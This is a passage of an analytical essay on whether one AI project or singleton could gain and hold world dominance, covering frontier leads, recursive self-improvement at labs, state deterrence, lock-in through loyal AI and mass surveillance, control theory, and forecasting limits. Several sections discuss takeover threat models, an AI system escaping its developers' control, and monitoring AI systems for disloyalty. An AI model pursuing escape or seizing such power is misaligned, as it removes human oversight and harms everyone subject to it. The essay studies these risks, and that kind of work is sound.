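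Small teams can still get near the frontier. Moonshot AI had about 300 employees when it released Kimi K3 in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, the release came days after the analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to get near the frontier. Western companies often explain such results by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought Kimi K3's results were too good for distillation alone to explain.

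But anyone who has a model's weights still needs computers to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. If two governments had the same model and one had a hundred times as many chips, that government could run a hundred times as many AI researchers, hackers and weapons designers. So even if Hanson is right that knowledge spreads, one project could get far ahead by owning most of the computers.

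Leading companies may also know things that have not spread. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its strongest evidence blacked out because Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining the speed-up might give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic has the kind of private advantage Yudkowsky described, though a leak could give it to other developers. Anthropic's best models are also private, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October. Raschka's comparison leaves out such models, so the real lead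 could be longer than three months.

### Whether AI research can keep accelerating

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that accelerating growth would last long enough to matter. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion requires a very strong claim about growth, and that its supporters have not given evidence strong enough to match. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Any single slow step can hold up the rest, and physical resources eventually run short.

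A simple model shows when the growing difficulty of research would stop AI progress from accelerating. In this model, AI does all the research, and the amount it does rises in proportion to its capability. Each time capability doubles, keeping up the same percentage growth takes 2^β times as much research. The percentage growth rate rises over time whenever β is below 1. If β is 0, research never gets harder and capability follows 1/(T−t). If β is 1, effort and difficulty double together, which gives steady exponential growth. If β is 2, difficulty rises faster than effort and capability increases by only a fixed amount each year.

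*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides some of the best-known evidence for Thorstad's point. They found that keeping computer chips improving at the same pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. An 18-fold rise is slightly more than four doublings, so β was about 0.2. Ideas did get harder to find, but if better chips had supplied a matching increase in researchers, progress would still have accelerated. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3, which would slow growth.

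Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Their effect depends on whether AI research is more like chip design or the economy at large, and the record is too short to be sure. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in the ratings of game-playing programs. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. The same progress therefore looks linear in rating points and exponential in odds of winning, and there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence.

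Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty, because they remain even when AI gets better at everything else. METR collected informal reports from Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model, and on average they thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's progress, however, was only about twice as fast as before. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if the 55% took no time at all, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. The reports may be exaggerated, but the calculation shows how a large speedup in part of the work can produce a modest one overall.

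METR's researchers looked for bottlenecks and, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz, report no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress within twelve months. They are not confident in this, because their understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. Their main estimate is a speed-up of 2 times, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They are confident that increased training compute was not the cause. Their best guess is that Anthropic's own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because of the redactions.

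OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, in the company's own research, agents' success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models completed half of tasks as long as 27 hours when a computer could check the answers. Naam argues that this gap between tests and real work is widening. OpenAI's figures support him on the present level of ability, but success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which suggests that ability is not stagnating.

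In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited an above-trend score for a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said the company was "pretty far from the end state of RSI" (recursive self-improvement), according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

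By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he linked it to the recent leap in Google's models and promised to keep people in charge of the process. The October report is better evidence than his remark because it was based on measurements and his remark, as reported, was not, though the report may have come too early to capture the change he described. If all three companies are speeding up, the gains from AI research are at least not confined to one of them.

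Outside computing, the time experiments take also limits progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in particle physics or drug development. AI could run many trials at once and learn more from each, but a thousand one-year trials in parallel still take a year. Similarly, an AI system could develop and test a cyberweapon almost entirely on computers, whereas a new missile defence needs factories, test ranges and time. If one project quickly gained a decisive advantage, it would therefore be more likely to do so through cyberattacks than through new hardware.

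### Deterrence between states

Governments would probably try to stop a rival from gaining control of the world. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any project that seemed close to dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Spies could tamper with a training run, hackers could shut down a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort missiles could destroy the building. Knowing this, states would not try to gain dominance. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

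*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that superintelligence could bring dominance. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The larger the advantage rivals expect, the more reason they have to act before another country gains it, so the expectation of total dominance might help to prevent it.

The analogy with nuclear weapons fails because of timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, from submarines if necessary, but sabotage works only before the rival's system is too strong to stop. States would need to know when to act, and they could not see a better algorithm from above as they can a large data centre. Foreign spies would also find it harder to assess a developer's progress than METR's researchers did. Those researchers examined Anthropic for eleven weeks by invitation, with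 internal data and about fifteen staff interviews, and still changed their minds about what was limiting progress.

Accelerating growth would make the timing harder. Under 1/(T−t), capability rises sixfold between six months and one month before T, so a government that waited for clear evidence might have only weeks to act. One that acted on suspicion could start a war over a project that was far from superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to reduce these dangers with inspections of AI projects, data centres built far from cities, and agreed rules about escalation. These measures would help, but inspections require cooperation between governments that expect each other to cheat.

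Forethought suggests that, besides threatening sabotage, other countries might demand a copy of the leading model's weights and threaten to go to war or cut off the equipment needed to make advanced chips. The threat to cut off equipment has some force because chipmaking depends on a few suppliers, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. It would have less force against a group of governments that controlled the whole supply chain. A private company is the least likely to escape such checks, since its own government has far more physical power and could take the project over.

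All these threats work on people who have something to lose and can call off their project. They would do little to restrain an AI system that had already escaped its developers' control. Deterrence would therefore have to stop governments before they built the system, when they might not realise how dangerous it was.

### Keeping a dominant position

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, an unlimited supply of reliably loyal AI systems, and a desire to stay in power. They argue that it could hold off human challengers because it would not depend on human help. A human dictator needs soldiers, engineers and tax collectors, who might refuse to work. If loyal AI systems did all the essential jobs, nobody could harm the institution by going on strike, so opponents would have to attack it.

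The institution would therefore need to control other people's access to military capability. An opponent trying to match its strength would have to build forces too large to hide easily. One trying to destroy it would need to do damage all over the world, because the institution could keep copies of everything important in many places. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about cybersecurity, since a world with one centre of power might be vulnerable to a hack that a more divided world would survive.

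The institution would also need to control who leaves for space, because people who settled beyond its reach could build their own civilisation and eventually return as a threat. This would matter less once the institution had sent out its own settlers and taken control of the resources within reach.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution would probably not need to control ideas. Authoritarian governments censor people because they depend on their subjects' cooperation, and this institution would not. It might still need to suppress some ideas if certain arguments could make its AI systems disloyal. If it relied on an older AI design because its goals were more stable, it would also have to stop others from inventing a better one.

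One argument that even extreme surveillance is affordable is based on the cost of giving every person a full-time AI watcher at least as capable as a human. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips cost about $10 an hour, and their combined computing power was estimated to roughly match a human brain's. At that price, one watcher would cost about $88,000 a year, and watchers for 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly six times the output of the world economy.

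The argument relies on prices falling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite estimates that computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. After ten years at the slow rate, watching everyone would still cost about as much as the world produces now. At the fast rate, it would cost about 2% of that. They also expect AGI to make the world much richer and lower prices further, and they think AI systems will far outnumber people by default. In either case, cost would not be much of an obstacle. The institution could also save money by watching only for dangerous weapons and unauthorised launches.

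A serious plot would involve many steps, each of which might give it away. If a plot had ten steps and each had an independent 50% chance of escaping notice, only about one plot in a thousand would go undetected. Across a thousand such plots, the chance that at least one stayed hidden would be about 62%. The institution would need to detect steps much more reliably than that, and to learn from the plots it caught. With a 90% chance of detecting each step, only one plot in ten billion would go unnoticed.

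AI systems would be harder to watch than people. A loyal system might see everything a more capable one did and still not understand why. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that the institution might have to keep the most advanced AI for itself, possibly by banning more capable systems. If it slowed its own research to make sure each new system was loyal, it would have to slow everyone else's too.

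## What steering a complex system requires

An agent without rivals could stop others from interfering with its plans, but it would still have to move the world towards the outcome it had chosen. Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, is the study of how to steer any changing system, from a steam engine to an economy. Some of the limits established in this field depend only on the system and the available ways of acting on it, so they apply however clever the controller is.

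A control system usually has five parts: a target, sensors, a model, levers and a correction loop. A home thermostat has simple versions of all five. Its target is the temperature on the dial, its sensor is a thermometer, and its lever is the switch for the heating. Its model is little more than the built-in assumption that heating warms the room. Its correction loop is to measure the temperature, compare it with the target, turn the heating on or off, and measure again.

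### Plans and feedback

The alternative to a correction loop is a plan fixed in advance. Suppose a heater runs at a constant power that keeps a room 16 degrees warmer than the air outside, so the room is at 21 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C, the room falls to 11 °C, unless the planner foresaw the cold and scheduled more heat. A thermostat with a strong enough heater would keep the room at about 21 °C without any forecast, even if someone opened a window or a crowd of guests arrived.

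Feedback means using measured errors to correct a system. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, trace it to 17th-century windmills and describe the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. A set of balls spins with the engine. When the engine speeds up, for whatever reason, the balls swing outwards and work a valve that lowers the steam pressure, which slows the engine.

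Feedback corrects an error only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, illustrate this with a cow. Part of its brain makes the body produce more heat when its blood cools. But if icy air blows past the animal, its brain gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby consider feedback inferior to acting on the causes of error, because feedback always lets some error through. A small error hardly matters when heating a room, but it matters a great deal if the error is the extinction of a species.

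Feedback also works badly when information arrives late. Suppose a ruler tries to keep a deer population at a fixed level by correcting the whole surplus or shortfall each year, using figures that are a year old. The surplus has been 10,000 for two years, and the population changes only when the ruler intervenes. Removing 10,000 deer brings the population to its target, but the next year's figures still show the old surplus, so the ruler removes another 10,000 and creates a shortfall. The population then swings between 10,000 too many and 10,000 too few forever. With figures two years old, the swings keep growing. Correcting only half the reported error each year is slower, but it would let the population settle in both cases.

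### What the levers can reach

In the early 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out which systems a given set of levers can steer. His result applies to systems of this form:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers that describe the system, such as the sizes of n populations, and dx/dt is how fast they are changing. The matrix A is a table of numbers that records how each population grows on its own and affects the others. The list u contains the lever settings, and the matrix B records how strongly each lever acts on each population. The system is controllable if some sequence of lever settings can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman proved that this is possible exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning its columns point in n independent directions.

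The columns of B are the directions in which the levers push the system directly. The columns of AB are the directions in which the system's own workings then carry those pushes, the columns of A²B are the directions after that, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. As Liu and Barabási explain, every state the levers can reach from rest is a combination of these columns, and higher powers of A add no new directions. If fewer than n of the columns are independent, the levers cannot reach every state.

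Suppose two populations don't affect each other, and a manager has one lever that adds the same number of animals to both or removes the same number from both. One population grows at a rate of 1 per year and the other at 2. Then B is the column (1, 1) and AB is the column (1, 2). The columns point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the manager can steer both populations.

The manager can change one population without changing the other by timing additions and removals that are the same for both. With continuous growth, an animal added in January becomes about 2.7 animals by the end of the year in the slow population and about 7.4 in the fast one. To gain 100 animals in the fast population and none in the slow one, the manager could add about 21 animals to each in January and remove about 58 from each at the end of December. By then the added animals and their offspring would number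 about 58 in the slow population and 158 in the fast one, so the removal would leave only the 100 extra animals in the fast population.

If both populations grow at a rate of 1, the manager can't steer both with one lever. AB is (1, 1), the same as B, so the rank is only 1. The difference between the populations changes at the rate (x₁ + u) − (x₂ + u), which is x₁ − x₂, because u cancels out. A gap of 10 animals widens to 27 in a year, whether the manager adds one animal to each population or a million. A superintelligence with the same lever could do no better, but it might invent another, such as a gene drive that affects only one of the species.

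A similar limit applies to what sensors can reveal. A system is observable if the sensor readings over time are enough to work out its complete state. If the matrix C records what the sensors measure, the system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

Suppose the manager's only sensor counts both populations together and shows 200 animals. If the growth rates are 1 and 2, an even split would grow to about 1,011 animals in a year, while 150 slow growers and 50 fast ones would grow to about 777. The manager could therefore use the second count to work out how many there were of each. If both growth rates are 1, the second count would be about 544 however the 200 were divided, and the manager could never work out the split from further counts.

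### How many parts a controller must push

Kalman's test needs every number in A, which nobody has for a real food web or society. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási used only the pattern of links instead. They relied on an earlier theorem that a network controllable for some choice of link strengths is controllable for almost all of them. They then calculated the smallest number of "driver nodes", the parts of the network that each need an independent signal from outside.

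Branching makes a network hard to control. If one node sends signals to three others, those three respond together, and a controller who pushes only the first node can't set them separately. Full control of these four nodes takes three independent signals. In general, each node can pass control on to at most one other. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an ending node. Each node that no link in this set points to needs its own signal.

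They applied the method to 37 networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Share that need their own signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Food web of Little Rock Lake | 183 | 54.1% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone users | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

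Liu and colleagues had expected gene networks to be easy to control and social networks to be hard, the opposite of what they found. Taken at face value, the results mean that one person could steer the manufacturing company's whole staff, while a manager of Little Rock Lake would have to act separately on more than half of its food web. The nodes that needed their own signals also tended not to be the best-connected ones, so a ruler who controlled only the best-connected people would miss many of those who needed to be controlled directly.

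These numbers depend on an assumption that Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) reject in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. Unless the data include a link from a node to itself, the method assumes that the node changes only when another node acts on it. But animals reproduce and die, and proteins break down, even when nothing else acts on them. If every node has its own rate of growth or decay, a single signal is enough to control almost any network. The proof extends the two-population example to more nodes. It ignores the links between nodes, gives each node a different rate, and shows that one lever connected to all of them can control them all if its changes are timed correctly.

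Cowan and colleagues call it neither reasonable nor practical to conclude that a single signal could control a food web. They argue against a yes-or-no test of controllability because nearly every system passes it. Liu and Barabási later explained how the two results fit together. A single signal is enough only because the nodes have different rates. If they all had exactly the same rate, the network would need as many signals as it would if they had no rates at all.

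A small difference in growth rates is enough to pass the test, but control then requires very large interventions. If the two populations grew at rates of 1 and 1.01, the manager could still increase the faster one by 100 animals and leave the other unchanged, but only by adding about 3,660 animals to each in January and removing about 9,950 from each in December. A 1% mistake in December would put both populations off by about 100, as much as the intended change. *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) finds that the energy needed to control a network depends strongly on how many nodes the controller drives directly, and that control is feasible if it drives all of them.

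Reaching a state is also easier than staying there. As Cowan and colleagues point out, a controller needs at least as many independent levers as quantities to hold constant. With growth rates of 1 and 2, the manager can hold the populations at 200 and 100, because each adds 200 animals a year and removing 200 from each cancels the growth. But removing the same number from each can't hold both populations at 100, because one adds 100 a year and the other 200. The manager could bring them to those levels but couldn't keep them there.

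All these results use linear equations, which describe most real systems only approximately and near a particular state. Their main lesson for a ruler, that controlling everything takes far more levers than controlling a few things, probably still holds. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) say in *Target control of complex networks* that controlling an entire large network is typically neither feasible nor necessary. Controlling only a chosen subset of the nodes takes fewer driver nodes than the standard method suggests.

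### Steering a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the system's behaviour. This sensitivity can also help a controller, because a small push can have a large effect. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to use that sensitivity.

Their method relies on the infinitely many repeating patterns that a chaotic system's irregular motion usually contains. These patterns are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system comes close to one, follows it briefly and then wanders off. The controller first records the system's behaviour, finds some of these patterns and picks the one that best suits its goal. This requires measurements of the system but no equations for it. The controller then waits until the system passes near the chosen pattern and slightly changes one setting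 so that the next pass falls on a path leading into the pattern. It measures again on each pass and corrects any new deviation while it is still small.

Ott and colleagues tested this on a simple chaotic equation called the Hénon map. The smaller the nudges they allowed, the longer the system took to come within range. According to their formula, cutting the maximum nudge to a tenth makes the average wait about 15 times as long. Random noise sometimes knocked the system out of the pattern, and the controller had to wait for it to come back within range. Within months, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two patterns at will.

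So chaos alone doesn't rule out control. A controller that can measure often enough needs to predict only as far as its next correction. But the nudges select among patterns the system already has, and Ott and colleagues did not try to create new ones. The method also relies on the system repeatedly coming back near the same state. The weather roughly does this, but a civilisation that is inventing new technologies or an ecosystem that is losing species does not.

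### Variety and models

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby found a limit on control that holds for any system, linear or not. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he describes a game played on a table with nine rows and three columns. A disturbance sets the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell they select is the outcome. No column contains the same outcome twice, so each outcome appears at most three times in the table, and the regulator can get it in at most three rows. The nine rows must therefore lead to at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes.

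Ashby called the general rule the law of requisite variety. If V stands for the logarithm of a number of possibilities, the variety of outcomes is at least V(disturbances) − V(responses). The regulator can lower this minimum only by having more responses, and it needs enough information to choose the right one. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits of information a day. The general's ten signallers can together send 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of what full control would require. By the same reasoning, Ashby concluded that Hitler's supposedly total control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power".

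A superintelligence running as billions of copies would have far more capacity than one dictator. It might also need less capacity than the simple law implies, because systems often absorb disturbances without help, as thick walls keep a house warm. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts a further term for this buffering. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby adds that disturbances that look independent may follow a pattern, which leaves fewer possibilities to deal with than there seem to be.

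A regulator can also succeed by accepting a wider range of outcomes. If a million disturbances are possible and the regulator has a thousand responses, then without buffering, at least a thousand different outcomes remain possible. A ruler will usually fail if only one of them is acceptable, but might never fail if all thousand are.

Conant and Ashby tried to show that a regulator also needs a model. They count regulation as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. They prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. This is a narrower claim than their paper's title, which is often quoted as if it were the theorem and seems to mean that nobody could steer a civilisation without a model of one.

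The proof considers a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If it shifted towards whichever of the two outcomes was more common overall, the outcomes would vary less, so it can't be one of the most successful regulators. All the responses that a most successful regulator makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep just one of them without doing any worse.

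But most people would call a fixed rule for responding to each state a policy. "If the room is cold, turn on the heating" is such a rule, and it contains almost no information about how rooms work. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators may be equally successful without being models, though these would be more complex than necessary. Their measure of success also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, so a regulator that kept a bedroom at exactly 5 °C all winter would get a perfect score.

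In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that the 1970 paper doesn't strictly prove the claim in its title, and offer a replacement theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, it keeps things within an acceptable range forever, for example by keeping a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as it senses more. However, these beliefs may be trivial, and they partly depend on how the observer chooses to describe the agent.

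A stronger result, the internal model principle, applies to perfect regulation. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels every disturbance of some class must contain a copy of the process that produces them. For example, a machine that held a boat perfectly still against the tides would need a part that moved in rhythm with the tides. Virgo and colleagues warn that this principle also rests on strong assumptions. A ruler who wanted perfect control might need a detailed simulation of society, but none of these theorems shows that a ruler who only wanted to keep a few things within limits would need one.

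### Applying this to a civilisation

The best-known argument that nobody could run a whole society from the centre comes from economics. According to Hayek (1945), the knowledge a planner would need exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the minds of separate people. A mechanic knows which machine is about to fail, and a shopkeeper knows which customers would accept a substitute. If one mind had all this information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. Since no mind does, Hayek saw the dispute over planning as being about who should plan, one authority or many individuals. Prices help individuals coordinate. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without having to know why.

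In control theory terms, Hayek's planner has poor sensors, while a market has millions of small correction loops close to the things they correct. Hayek later argued that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Until someone tries to sell a new kind of product, nobody knows how many people will buy it, not even its future buyers, so a planner who could read everyone's present thoughts perfectly still wouldn't find the answer in them.

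One reply is that computers could do what human planners could not. Oskar Lange, whose defence of market socialism Hayek was answering, wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve a planner's equations in less than a second. This missed Hayek's main point, that the difficulty was getting the right numbers into the equations. AI strengthens the reply because it can collect information as well as process it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a surveillance scheme in which every person has a full-time AI watcher. Such watchers would learn much of what the mechanic and the shopkeeper know.

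That knowledge would still be spread over billions of watchers. A central system would have to gather it or let the watchers decide things locally, which would be decentralised planning again. But the watchers could all have the same aim and report honestly, whereas people have different aims and often hide what they know. Hayek's argument is therefore weaker against a large group of loyal AI systems than against a government ministry, but it remains strong for knowledge that people create by acting. The central system could run experiments or simulate people's reactions, but experiments take time, and a simulation of something new may be wrong.

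The people under its control would change too. With better computers and AI assistants, they would invent more products, start more organisations and find more ways round the rules. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of participants. A thousand participants make about 500,000 pairs, while ten thousand make about 50 million. If the ruler's computing power and the number of participants both grew tenfold, the ruler would have only a tenth as much computing power for each pair. This matters only if the ruler has to keep track of pairs, as it might if it were looking for conspiracies. It could ignore them when tracking total energy use or the size of the population.

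Unlike a heated room, people also react to being steered. When England taxed houses by their number of windows, owners bricked up windows. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats such situations as a game between several regulators, in which a player who does badly changes strategy before the next round. A rule that works at first may therefore stop working once people learn how it works.

A ruler could avoid much of this by keeping its subjects' lives simple, as farmers do with livestock. It could keep the most advanced AI for itself, ban most new technologies, and limit who could meet or trade. This might work very well if the ruler wanted only obedience, but not if it wanted a creative and varied civilisation, because the restrictions would destroy that creativity and variety.

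A powerful agent could plausibly keep a few broad features of a civilisation within limits. Central banks already do a modest version of this. Many try to keep inflation near 2%, mainly by changing interest rates, without setting the price of bread or knowing what most goods cost. Their control is loose. American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022 and was back to 3% a year later, after sharp rises in interest rates, though economists disagree about how much of the fall those rises caused. A singleton with better sensors and many more levers could probably keep population, pollution or land use within a chosen range much more reliably. Deciding what each person believes, or which species live in each patch of forest, would take vastly more information and more levers, and people and other living things would keep disrupting the result.

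Some broad features, however, depend on details. Inflation is an average over millions of prices, so mistakes about individual prices largely cancel out. But the survival of a species could depend on stopping a single engineered virus. A ruler would have to stop every such threat, and even small chances of missing one add up. To keep a feature like this within limits, the ruler would need either close control over the few activities that could produce such a threat or a world in which no single failure could do that much damage.

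## How far ahead anyone could see

To stop a threat in time, a ruler usually has to see it coming. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to predict events much better than people do, and in many fields it surely would. But there are several arguments that nobody can see far into the future, and that greater intelligence would help only a little.

### Chaos and the two-week limit

Small errors in a chaotic system grow roughly exponentially. The time they take to make a forecast useless is

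T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Suppose a forecaster measures temperature to within 0.1 °C and can tolerate an error of 5 °C. The error has to grow 50-fold, which takes about 11 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by 20 days, to about 31, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. To forecast a century ahead, the forecaster would have to shrink the starting error by a factor of about 10⁵⁵⁰⁰, which is far larger than the number of atoms in the visible universe (about 10⁸⁰).

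Real weather may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storms, and then spread to the larger scales. Each improvement in measurement would therefore extend forecasts by less than the last. If the first added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed ten days. Meteorologists have usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

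Research with AI weather models has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used Google DeepMind's model GraphCast to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process. The changes were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the average error at ten days by 86%. A smaller set of forecasts, adjusted over a longer period, still had some skill after 33 days.

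They could only do this in hindsight, since they needed to know how the weather turned out to find the right starting conditions. Even so, the result seemed to show that month-long forecasts were possible with accurate enough measurements of the atmosphere. But the same starting conditions improved four-day forecasts by 21% in Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Many of the changes to the starting conditions had evidently made up for GraphCast's own faults.

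A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, weakened the result further. They kept the starting conditions fixed and made small changes to GraphCast itself, again knowing how the weather had turned out. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from changing the starting conditions. Letting the changes to the model differ from day to day cut the error by 87%. Someone who knows how the weather turned out can adjust a forecast to match it in many ways, and some of those adjustments may work only for that stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim are now less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on forecasting.

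AI models are also a poor guide to how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. In physics-based models, tiny errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, much as Lorenz expected. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models usually lack this explosive growth, which they attribute to training data that leave out small, fast features of the weather. The omission seems to help the forecasts. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, an AI trained only on the slow, large-scale variables forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on complete data. It had learned the average effect of the small features without tracking them.

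Forecasters who care only about broad features may therefore do better by ignoring detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) built a model that forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. On several measures, it beat the leading European physics-based system at five to six weeks ahead. Ignoring detail doesn't guarantee success, though. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year. Some became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some failed to reproduce even the seasons.

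Chaos in the weather alone makes many details of history unpredictable. On 9 August 1945 an American bomber set out to drop an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Kokura, found it covered by cloud and smoke, and went on to Nagasaki. Nobody could have said a year earlier which city would survive. But Japan was losing the war regardless of the weather, and many people had foreseen its defeat. Chaos doesn't affect every feature of the future equally, so the formula applies to a trajectory only if the trajectory depends on details that chaos makes unpredictable.

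### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a different argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will later discover, since anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. He meant this to apply to machines too, because he thought no predictor could work out its own future results in advance.

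An expert on world politics in 1930 could not have foreseen the Cold War's nuclear stand-off by studying politics harder, because nuclear fission had not yet been discovered. H. G. Wells had described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, but he imagined that they would keep exploding for weeks, and he had no way of knowing whether real ones were possible.

Popper's argument is strong against predicting the content of discoveries and weaker against predicting their general direction. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and it did so for decades, by methods he couldn't have described. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions. His argument also concerns a predictor's own discoveries. A superintelligence that already understood most of what humans would learn in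 the next thousand years could foresee those discoveries, as a teacher foresees what a class will find out. It still couldn't foresee its own discoveries, which would probably matter most in a world it dominated.

One reply is that discoveries will run out. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes technological maturity, a hypothetical stage at which all major technologies have been invented. After that, no new weapon or machine could disrupt anyone's plans. Surprises would become rarer even before then, as inventors used up the possibilities. Forethought also expects an intelligence explosion to compress much of this progress into years or decades, so maturity might come soon.

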